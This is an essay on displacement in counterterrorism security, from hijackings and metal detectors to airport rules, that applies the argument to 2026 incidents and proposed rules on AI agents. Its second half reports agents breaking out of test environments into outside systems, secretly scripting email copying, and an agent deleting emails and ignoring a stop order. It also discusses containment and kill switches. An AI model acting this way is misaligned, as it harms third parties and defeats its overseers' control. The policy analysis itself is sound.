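Suppose method *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ and does harm *h*ᵢ when it succeeds. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible picks the method with the largest *p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. If the best method has an expected harm of *v*₁ and the next best *v*₂, a rule that completely closes the best one saves only

*v*₁ − *v*₂

per attempt, because the attacker moves on to the next.

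Suppose attack methods A, B and C succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and each does 100 units of harm when it works.

| Methods closed | What the attacker uses | Expected harm per attempt | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 50 | – |
| A | B | 40 | 10 |
| B | A | 50 | 0 |
| A and B | C | 10 | 40 |

An official who judged the two rules separately would credit them with savings of 10 and 0, although together they save 40. Once both rules are in force, dropping the one against A raises the expected harm by 40, from 10 to 50, which is four times what that rule saves on its own. If the press accounts of the 2025 audit are right, making passengers take off their shoes similarly mattered more once the body scanners had closed off other hiding places.

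A general measure that lowered all three chances by a fifth would reduce the expected harm from 50 to 40, as much as closing A completely would. The attacker couldn't avoid it by switching methods.

The assumption that everyone switches is too pessimistic. Some attackers will give up if the next best method isn't worth the effort or the risk of prison. If a share *s* of attackers switch and the rest stop, the saving is *v*₁ − *s* × *v*₂. If half the attackers give up after A closes, the rule saves 30 per attempt instead of 10.

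It is too optimistic to assume that attackers and the public measure harm in the same way. If security measures block a method that kills few people, a group that wants ransom or publicity may switch to one that kills more, and the measures would then increase deaths.

Attackers may also choose less carefully than the model assumes. *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2014) argues that many terrorists, quite possibly most, pick targets in a way that looks random to anyone trying to predict it. This is a fair objection to the model, but it doesn't support rules against single methods. If attackers choose at random among a hundred equally good methods, blocking one prevents at most one attempt in a hundred, even if everyone who would have used it gives up.

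### The metal detectors of 1973

The best evidence on displacement comes from a U.S. government rule that required airlines to begin screening every passenger and cabin bag for weapons at American airports by January 5, 1973. There were 124 hijackings and attempted hijackings of American airliners from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973, and ten more by the autumn of 1976.

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes estimated how many hijackings the screening had deterred. Using data through 1972, he related the number of hijackings to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast hijackings for the following years as if screening had never started and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. The forecasts gave 41 to 60 additional hijackings, though his summary gives 41 to 67.

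The drop in hijackings may also have had causes other than screening. On February 15, 1973, the United States and Cuba signed a treaty under which each would extradite or punish hijackers. The treaty probably helped, but the share of hijackers of American planes who tried to go to Cuba had already fallen from 96 percent in 1969 to 25 percent in 1972.

The other explanation, that hijacking was a worldwide fad that faded by itself, is unlikely to account for most of the American decline. Hijackings outside the United States fell from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in the years after, a drop of about 57 percent in the yearly rate, compared with 88 percent in the United States. Landes used the foreign count as a measure of the fad. He calculated that halving that count would have prevented 19 to 23 of the 124 American hijackings, while raising the average chance of capture from 45 to 80 percent would have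 prevented 68 to 78. The comparison is imperfect because some foreign airports were also installing metal detectors.

Landes put the cost of screening at $3.24 million to $9.25 million per hijacking deterred, in 1974 dollars and without counting passengers' time. The higher figure assumes that the Cuban treaty caused all of the increase in the risk of capture once a hijacking had begun. Landes counted only hijackings, so if the same people took hostages somewhere else instead, part of the spending only changed their method of attack.

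Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether measures against one kind of transnational terrorist attack affected the others. They fitted a model to quarterly counts of different kinds of attack from 1968 to 1988, in which each kind could depend on past counts of all the others. Hijackings fell after the metal detectors arrived, while other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to kidnappings and other hostage-taking as roughly one for one.

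*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that the terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties in the 1970s than hijackings did. If one kidnapping had replaced each hijacking, the public would have been worse off, at least in deaths and injuries.

For their systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism program with even moderate rigor. Five covered airport screening. *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a summary of the review by the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, reports average effects of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. Both effects were statistically significant, but the effect on total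 attacks was not.

Those two numbers cancel neatly, but the evidence behind them is limited. Enders, Sandler or one of their coauthors wrote four of the five studies, so these are hardly five independent tests. The review also adds together incidents that differ greatly in severity. The combined effect isn't statistically significant, but there could still be a real reduction or increase that the data were too noisy to show.

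### Who switched

Landes and the later economists also counted partly different people. Until 1972, most hijackers of American planes wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to avoid prosecution. Kidnapping a diplomat would not have gotten them there. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that a terrorist group that wants money, publicity or the release of prisoners can get all of them by taking hostages on the ground.

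Landes could be right that screening deterred dozens of hijackings, and Enders and Sandler could also be right that terrorists switched to other methods, since people moved to a close substitute if they had one and mostly stopped if they didn't. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) provides some support for the claim that people without a substitute stopped. It separates hijackings by motive and finds that attempts became less likely after airports installed metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints. Diversions to Cuba became rarer once Cuba made hijacking a crime, which took away what those hijackers wanted.

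Some hijackers found ways around the detectors instead. Hijackings picked up again between 1978 and 1981. Some hijackers got plastic guns past the machines. On East Coast flights, people who wanted asylum in Cuba threatened to light bottles of supposedly flammable liquid, about 25 years before the liquids plot of 2006. Metal detectors are a fairly general measure against guns and knives, but attackers found nonmetal weapons after only about five years.

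### Softer targets

Attackers can keep the weapon and change the target. The United States strengthened its embassies in 1976 and again in 1985. Attacks on embassy grounds became less common, but terrorists attacked more American diplomats outside the walls.

The obvious softer target at an airport is the crowd waiting in front of the checkpoint. The Global Terrorism Database, a public catalog of attacks, lists 20 attacks on airports in the United States and Europe between 1998 and 2011, which killed 64 people, and 31 attacks on aircraft. Stewart and Mueller add that of 53 known cases of Muslim terrorists planning or imagining attacks in the United States after September 11, only two included an airport building as a target. There is little sign in these figures of a shift from planes to terminals, but they don't cover the 2016 attacks at the Brussels and Istanbul airports.

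The terminal also shows how easily a calculation can miss displacement. In 2004 the RAND Corporation suggested that Los Angeles International Airport hire more check-in staff and open more screening lanes. This would cost about $5 million a year and reduce the number of people exposed to a luggage bomb in the departure lines by 80 to 90 percent, but it would not protect the arrivals hall. Stewart and Mueller average the two halls and assume a 45 percent reduction in risk. They admit that this is probably too high, because a bomber can walk to the arrivals hall instead, which would bring the reduction close to zero. In 2011 a suicide bomber killed 37 people in the baggage claim area of Moscow's Domodedovo airport.

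Criminologists are more skeptical about displacement than economists. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, calls displacement the exception in research on ordinary crime. When it occurs, it usually cancels only part of the reduction in crime. In nearby places that got no extra protection, crime is about as likely to fall as to rise, and such a fall is known as diffusion of benefits. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) apply this argument to airport metal detectors and object to treating displacement as inevitable. Findings about burglars may not apply to terrorists, though, because many burglars take an easy opportunity when they see one, while a terrorist group may plan for months and still has a cause to serve if one method is blocked.

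Research on terrorism itself has since found cases with little displacement. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, by Perry, Apel and colleagues, studied the barrier that Israel began building around the West Bank in 2002, using data on attacks from 1999 to 2011. Builders finished different sections at different times, so the researchers could compare where attacks happened with where the barrier stood. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Security Effectiveness of the Israeli West Bank Barrier* (2016), reports fewer suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths "with little if any apparent displacement". It credits the barrier together with the security activities around it, so the barrier alone may have done less. The barrier is a general measure, since it stands between attackers and every target on the other side, whatever they carry, so the model would predict little displacement.

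Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether the security measures after September 11 shifted attacks on American targets to other countries. In data from 1994 to 2013, attacks on American targets fell both inside and outside the United States after September 11, so the researchers rejected displacement. They suggest that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with local wars and never planned to travel. This is good evidence against displacement to other countries, but it doesn't separate the effect of airport screening from that of other government measures after 2001, or show whether attackers switched weapons.

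A later paper by the same researchers, *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020), reports that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 percent before October 2001 to about 64 percent afterwards. Attacks on other countries' targets showed no significant change. The researchers conclude that American counterterrorism measures unintentionally made the threat abroad more lethal.

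The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan explain much of this rise. Without attacks in those two countries, it was 18 percentage points instead of 41. The share of attacks that are fatal can also rise without any increase in their number. If 23 of 100 attacks are fatal and 64 of the nonfatal ones stop happening, the same 23 make up 64 percent of the remaining 36. Security that discourages amateurs would produce this pattern without making any attack worse.

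Attackers could also keep the target and use more force. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017) describes a study by Hsu and McDowall of attacks on aviation and American diplomatic targets between 1970 and 2001. They found that these attacks did not become more likely to cause casualties after security increased. *Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets*, which uses worldwide data from 1970 to 2016, finds that militants use suicide attacks more often against well-protected targets and that these attacks succeed more often there. Hard targets may attract the most capable groups. But the finding is also consistent with attackers changing their method to reach a particular target, which is the kind of displacement that matters most for a rule about shoes or bottles.

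None of these studies isolates such a rule. The screening studies in the 2006 Campbell review by Lum and her colleagues cover no airport measure introduced after 2001. *Threats to Aviation*, a 2016 conference abstract, outlines a plan to test the liquids rule, body scanners and random inspections on data from 1970 to 2015, but reports no results. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research and found much support for the idea that removing opportunities prevents terrorism, but they listed displacement and adaptation among the subjects that need more work.

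### Worse bombs

The best argument for method-specific rules is that they can save lives even when attackers switch methods, if the new method is less reliable. Officials and some critics make this argument about the failed bombs of 2001 and 2009. They point out that screening had made simpler devices hard to carry aboard.

Screening could greatly reduce harm even if officers never catch anybody. If it pushes bombers from a device that works 65 percent of the time to one that works 30 percent of the time, it cuts the expected harm by more than half, even though the checkpoint would score zero on covert tests.

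The record supports the argument only weakly. Two of the five bombs that passengers carried onto planes in the plots described earlier failed to explode, which is statistically consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. We also don't know how often the same bomb-makers would have failed without passenger screening.

Both bombers were working around the kind of screening airports already had before September 2001, so their failures are weak evidence of whether the newer rules against a single hiding place add any protection.

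The 2006 plot is a better example of attackers changing methods, if Hawley is right that the plotters chose liquids to get past the screening used at the time. Preparing such bombs took time, and British police used that time to watch the group. Relying on such delays is still risky, because airport security might not have stopped the plotters once the bombs were ready.

Attackers can also improve an unreliable device. Officials seized another underwear bomb in 2012, so somebody had kept working on the idea after it failed. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler likewise conclude from the plastic guns that governments have to keep updating their defenses. If a rule helps by making attackers use an unreliable bomb, its benefit shrinks as they learn to build a better one.

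### When closing one method pays

All of this fits into one comparison. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *r* the share of attackers who would use the old method if it were open, and *C* the yearly cost of closing it, including passengers' time. If the rule works perfectly, it pays when

*a* × *r* × (*v*₁ − *s* × *v*₂) > *C*,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are now the expected losses in money from an attempt by the old method and by the next best one.

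The 2018 cost study assumes 0.15 attempts a year and a $25 billion loss from each successful attack. Suppose that half of the attackers would use the old method, which succeeds 7 percent of the time, and that the next best method succeeds 5 percent of the time. Closing the old method then saves about $38 million a year if all of those attackers switch and about $131 million if none do. A rule that takes ten seconds of every passenger's time costs about $100 million a year at $40 an hour, so it is worth the money only if fewer than about a third of them switch. These inputs are guesses, but they show why a rule that looks trivial to each passenger needs good evidence about how many attackers would switch.

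A security measure is easier to justify when it burdens people little, even if attackers might switch methods. In 1971 a hijacker known as D. B. Cooper took $200,000 in ransom and escaped by parachute. Seventeen others tried something similar, and none succeeded. The rear doors of the two types of plane they used were then modified so that nobody could open them in flight. A hijacker who jumped from a forward door instead was likely to hit the plane. According to Landes, nobody tried it after 1972. This can't be attributed to the doors alone, since imprisoned hijackers received sentences averaging 43 years and airport screening began in January 1973. The modification blocked only one escape route, but it was still sensible because it required nothing of passengers and the remaining route was much worse for hijackers.

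A ban can be useful even if attackers eventually find another method that works as well. One that delays plotters by even a week can be valuable while police are still looking for them, which was roughly Schneier's argument for the emergency measures of August 2006. That argument no longer applies once the police have made their arrests.

Whether attackers will reuse a method is harder to judge. By 2012 officials had good reason to expect more bombs under clothing, but it was only a guess that a passenger would carry one in a printer cartridge. Whether the next attacker would choose a method if nothing blocked it depends on how well it works and who knows how to use it. Those facts are much better evidence than how frightening the last attempt was.

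The money could also go to arrests and intelligence, which reduce *a*, the number of attempts, and attackers can't avoid that by changing method. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler group arrests and intelligence with military raids as proactive measures and warn that such measures can provoke a backlash. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months and took about a year to return to normal. An ordinary police investigation seems much less likely to cause a backlash.

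A rule that was worthwhile when officials introduced it may have no benefit once conditions change. The ban on small knives, for instance, does little to prevent hijackings now that cockpit doors are reinforced. Officials could give each new rule an end date or name the condition that would end it, as they did with the laptop ban. As the shoe rule showed, they should still test how well the checkpoint works without a rule before dropping that rule.

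## What was restricted after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online library of AI models and data. Lawmakers and banks then had to decide what to restrict, as aviation officials do after a plot. Two governments had already restricted particular AI products for other reasons.

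An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide to liability, explains that an agent breaks its goal into steps and may browse the web, run code, send emails or move data. The software that lets it act, such as an agent framework, a code runner or a connection to an outside service, is called an agent tool. An agent usually needs passwords or accounts too. Officials can therefore restrict the tool, the model, the agent's access, or the companies that build and run it.

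### No outbreak that lasted

In an outbreak, AI agents act, and persist or spread, outside the control of the people who run them. No self-sustaining outbreak was publicly known by early December 2026. In the known incidents, agents exceeded their limits, mostly during tests and sometimes in ordinary use. Sourbut (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*: agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but a full escape remains hypothetical.

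The Hugging Face breach lasted about two and a half days, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the breach ended.

In May, an attack forced RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, to suspend new accounts. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that researchers did not link the attack to OpenAI agents until September. OpenAI said it was investigating. Such delays are a reason for some caution, because a less visible incident could go unnoticed for a while.

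Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. His warning was a forecast, and ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) also treats a takeover as a scenario. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the FAA in November, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be responsible. He also said he was 98 percent certain the outages were not cyberattacks, and investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

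Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software like a person and hides other problems. The objection seems fair, since OpenAI says its models caused the July breach by resorting to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which doesn't require a wish to escape.

These are the main incidents:

- In May, a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*.
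- In June, an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.
- In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.
- Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during tests.
- Meta's models also carried out hacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, who gives no details.
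- On September 20, an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot without permission during training, and the company stopped the run, as the Press Trust of India reported.

Counts of incidents differ widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to August 7, or about 340 in total. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 since 2022, according to Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The two counts must use very different thresholds, so neither reliably shows how common serious breaches are.

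### Named tools and named models

China restricted a specific AI agent tool, OpenClaw, about four months before the Hugging Face breach. The tool, by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, appeared in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and handles jobs such as email and travel check-ins. In March 2026, Chinese state enterprises and government agencies, including some of the country's largest banks, received notices not to install it on office computers. The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* reports that some notices also covered personal phones on company networks, while others only required prior approval. Many organizations had to report copies they had already installed.

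The notices responded to the risk of cyberattacks and data leaks, not to agents breaking out of tests. The risk arose because OpenClaw needs broad access to a user's files and can communicate with the outside world.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax meanwhile launched their own OpenClaw-compatible tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, and a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for OpenClaw apps. Shares in Tencent and MiniMax fell after news of the notices, so investors apparently thought the restrictions would hurt those companies' tools too.

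A Chinese government vulnerability database also published security guidelines for OpenClaw. Under the guidelines, users should give it as few permissions as possible, limit its exposure to the internet and keep its activity logs switched on. The same advice would make sense for almost any agent tool.

On June 12, the U.S. Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after the company unveiled them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that Anthropic would disable both models for all customers. The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic then made Fable 5 widely available but offered Mythos 5 only to American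 organizations that the government had approved.

This order also answered a different concern, because the government was worried about what people might do with Fable 5. Anthropic said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards and could use it to discover software flaws. The order came a month before the Hugging Face breach.

A later American proposal would restrict models by country of origin. Two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act on October 1. It would bar Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from government devices. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill went to committee.

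### What agents can reach, and who keeps the records

Other measures apply to agents regardless of the model or tool they use. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on September 3, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for using agents securely. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the bill asks organizations to keep a continuous inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

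A company can use an inventory to see what to switch off, though the inventory itself doesn't stop an agent. A log can shorten an investigation. Such records might have helped with the RubyGems attack, which researchers took about four months to trace. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the standards would require several levels of security, the same idea as the TSA's layers.

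Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents before the July breach, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. His main concern was consumers, and he wanted agents to act in their users' interests.

Several American banks have already limited their own agents, according to banking and industry sources cited on November 23 in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The fuller text in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* says the banks are separating agents from critical systems and reviewing "kill switches" to disconnect them. Four sources supported each of those claims. Two said banks are restricting agents' credentials and isolating test systems from the ones used in daily business. Only one described limits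 on how long an agent can work.

No bank had been affected by such an incident. Three sources said that some of the controls existed before the July breach and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. Switching off an agent can interrupt work, and one source said banks are testing backup processes for loans and fraud detection.

### Liability, shutdown powers and limits on capability

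Existing law may not cover the companies whose agents broke into other systems. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that someone knowingly accessed a computer without authorization, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to do that. A former Justice Department cybersecurity official told Johnson that he would not rely on the current law to bring such a charge. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thinks the defense of ignorance weakens with each incident, because a company that has seen its agents break into systems can hardly claim it didn't know they might.

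Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. According to MeriTalk, it would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. That would give companies a reason to watch for new hacking methods as well as known ones, although courts would have to decide which precautions are reasonable.

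Companies are also using contracts to shift the risk onto others. Dickinson Wright points to a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a clause may decide which company pays, but it can't protect a developer from prosecution.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

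Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach of Hugging Face. A method-specific rule at least addresses the last plot, but this bill might not have applied to that breach. It covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, while the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

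The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill could apply to tests inside a company. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it in November and might advance it without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

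The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes abilities such as getting into secured systems without authorization and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and that violators could get up to 20 years in prison. A pause that broad could prevent breaches during the testing of new models, whatever tools the agents used, but it would also stop much harmless work.

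None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the new Congress meets on January 3. Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation and can veto their bills.

| What it targets | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A named tool | Chinese notices against OpenClaw | No known repeal |
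| Named models | US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted within three weeks |
| Models from one country | China FIREWALL Act | In committee |
| Agents' access | US banks' own limits | In use at several banks |
| Agents' access and records | Stop Rogue AI Act | Not passed |
| Developers and operators | AI Agent Accountability Act | Not passed |
| Shutdown powers | AI Kill Switch Act | In committee |
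| Shutdown powers | FRONTIER Act | Not passed; under revision |
| Capability | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both chambers |

### How many incidents a tool ban would have stopped

A ban on the tool used in one incident can prevent a later one only if officials learn of the first in time and the later agents need the same tool. The table applies this test to 12 incidents: the nine in the list above, the RubyGems attack and two others. In one, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts in the autumn to secretly copy outgoing emails, but never ran them. In the other, according to the research company Transluce, agents tried and failed to hack a Canadian and an American government website. 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026) reports that Transluce could not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI.

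| Incident | When it happened | Would a ban on an earlier incident's tool have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (four incidents) | April to July for three of them | Probably not; too early |
| Google | May | No; too early |
| RubyGems | May | No; too early |
| Medicare portal | June | No; too early |
| Hugging Face | July | No; too early |
| OpenAI training run | September | Unclear; tool not identified |
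| OpenAI email scripts | Autumn | Unclear; tool not identified |
| Canadian and American government sites | Reported by October 1 | Unclear; operator not established |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear; too little detail |

None of the twelve incidents is known to be one that a tool ban could have stopped. A ban almost certainly could not have stopped eight of them, and the public accounts of the other four are too thin to tell.

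Those eight happened too early for such a ban. The public apparently first learned that AI agents were behind one of the 12 when Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16. OpenAI's role became public on July 21. If OpenAI's agents used the same software against RubyGems in May and Hugging Face in July, an immediate ban after the first attack might have prevented the second, but in May nobody had publicly connected the first to AI agents. Anthropic's fourth case involved an early version of an older model, so it probably happened before July as well.

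The September and autumn incidents at OpenAI are the best candidates for ones a tool ban could have prevented, since both came after the July breach of Hugging Face and involved the same company. But public accounts don't identify any agent tool that all three incidents had in common. They give more detail about the models. An internal research prototype called IM1 was mainly responsible for the July breach, and a ban on publicly available tools would not have covered it. Ordering OpenAI to stop running agents altogether would have prevented both later incidents, but that would have shut down one company's work rather than banned a tool.

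The product restrictions that governments actually imposed were also a poor match for these incidents. China's notices against OpenClaw applied to Chinese offices, while the developers known to be involved were American. Banning a single model would also have missed most of Anthropic's four incidents, which involved four different models.

There were probably many more incidents than these 12. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity, and some of those cases may have shared a tool that a ban could have removed in time.

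## Whether banning the tools of a first AI outbreak would repeat the pattern

A ban on the tool used in a first AI outbreak would target the last incident, much as the rules on shoes and liquids targeted the last plot. According to Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, Schneier coined the phrase "security theater" to describe the TSA. But his two essays on AI restrictions from the summer of 2026 don't compare those restrictions to airport rules. Kashyap (2026), in *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who’s attesting the agent?*, uses the phrase for AI governance that mainly serves compliance. HSToday's *In Transportation Security Speed Wins*, by an aviation security professional, discusses AI as a threat to transportation security. It warns that AI helps attackers invent new methods quickly, while regulators often need years to deploy a countermeasure.

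The comparison between airport measures and AI restrictions is therefore an inference from the two records, and the switching times in this table are rough guesses.

| AI restriction | Airport counterpart | What an agent or its operator needs to get around it | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a named tool | Limit on liquids | Another tool, or a renamed copy | Hours to weeks |
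| Register of agents | Watchlist | An unregistered agent, or the identity of a registered one | No time at all if nobody checks |
| Limits on credentials and access | Cockpit door | A flaw in the barrier, or a person who opens it | Minutes, or never |

### A tool ban and the liquids rule

Like the liquids rule, a tool ban restricts something easy to recognize because the danger itself is hard to see. An IT department can search its computers for a program's name, but it can't tell from the name what the agent will do.

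A program's name is an even less reliable basis for a ban than a bottle's size. OpenClaw was renamed twice in a single month, according to Easton's *The Complete OpenClaw Renaming Saga* (2026). The cause was a trademark dispute, but somebody avoiding a ban could rename a copy just as easily. Substitutes also appeared quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in March that China's biggest cloud companies had adopted OpenClaw or a spinoff within several weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese security guidelines told users to avoid copies from third-party sites, so closing the official download page would not have removed the tool.

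Officials could instead ban any software that lets a model run code and use outside accounts. This ban would be much harder to get around, but it would cover most useful agents.

*The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier, 2026) makes a similar argument against banning a particular model. Much of an agent's ability comes from its harness, the ordinary code that connects a model to the user and to tools such as web search. People can improve a harness without huge amounts of data or a data center. Schneier reports that a Prague company used a better harness and a much smaller model to reproduce the few results of Anthropic's Mythos that outsiders could verify. He assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year behind. On that estimate, a ban may delay people who need the very best model by months, but anyone else can switch to another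 tool almost at once.

### A register and a watchlist

A register identifies agents whatever method they use, much as a watchlist does with people. It also shares a watchlist's main weakness, since it can't include an agent nobody has reported. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* (2026) cites a Cyberhaven report that more than half of the use of platforms such as Claude and Perplexity went through personal accounts that employers could not see. It also cites IBM data showing that the share of organizations requiring IT approval for new AI tools fell from 45 to 38 percent in a year. So many companies would probably submit an incomplete list in good faith.

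The comparison changes if other systems refuse every agent that is not on the register, because a no-fly list lets strangers through. The register would then work more like the badges that airport workers carry, and an outsider would need a stolen badge or one that somebody had failed to cancel. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, by a security executive at the company Optiv, recommends giving each agent a unique identity, a clear owner and credentials that expire quickly. Expiring credentials would limit the harm from a badge that nobody cancels.

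A register may also be put to new uses. In an article archived on Schneier's website (*Essays*, 2026), Schneier and Cindy Cohn argue that the surveillance built after September 11 has "grown far beyond that justification". A public register of agents would show who runs them and for what purpose, which police, competitors and immigration officers might all want to know. A company's own inventory carries less of this risk because it can stay inside the company.

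### Access limits and the cockpit door

Whatever tool or model an agent uses, it needs access to a system to damage it. Access limits therefore resemble the cockpit door, which Schneier still considers one of the two most important improvements since 2001.

The 2026 incidents give this comparison some support. *AI agents are going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Closing the connection would probably have prevented them, whatever tool the agents were using. OpenAI's case is less encouraging. Its isolated test environment was itself an access limit, and capable agents that kept looking for a way out got around it.

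IBM reported that 92 percent of the organizations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls. That figure alone can't show that the controls prevent breaches, because the share lacking them might also be high among organizations that had no breach.

Access limits also do little to prevent harm from an agent that already has permission. In February, Summer Yue, who heads alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for approval. It erased hundreds of emails instead and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). She had to shut it down at her computer. The cockpit door had the same weakness on the Germanwings flight, because the co-pilot who crashed the plane was already inside.

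Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity makes a broader version of this objection in SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026). He compares privilege to a volume knob that anyone can turn down, and agency to a mixing board with separate controls for context, intent, behavior and so on. He says nobody yet knows how to govern agency. That may be true, but a company can still require a person's approval before an agent deletes a thousand messages. Software has to enforce that requirement, because an agent can ignore a request such as Yue's instruction to wait.

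### Four conditions for closing one method

The displacement research suggests that blocking one method of attack is most worthwhile when attackers would otherwise use it again, their alternatives are clearly worse, the rule puts little burden on other people, and even a delay is valuable.

There is little evidence that the agents in the main 2026 incidents would have reused a particular tool. The evidence is stronger for deliberate attackers. Il Foglio reports that a group with suspected links to China used OpenClaw and other open-source tools against Taiwan's government in July. Attackers evidently do reuse useful tools, but people who are already breaking hacking laws are unlikely to obey a ban on software.

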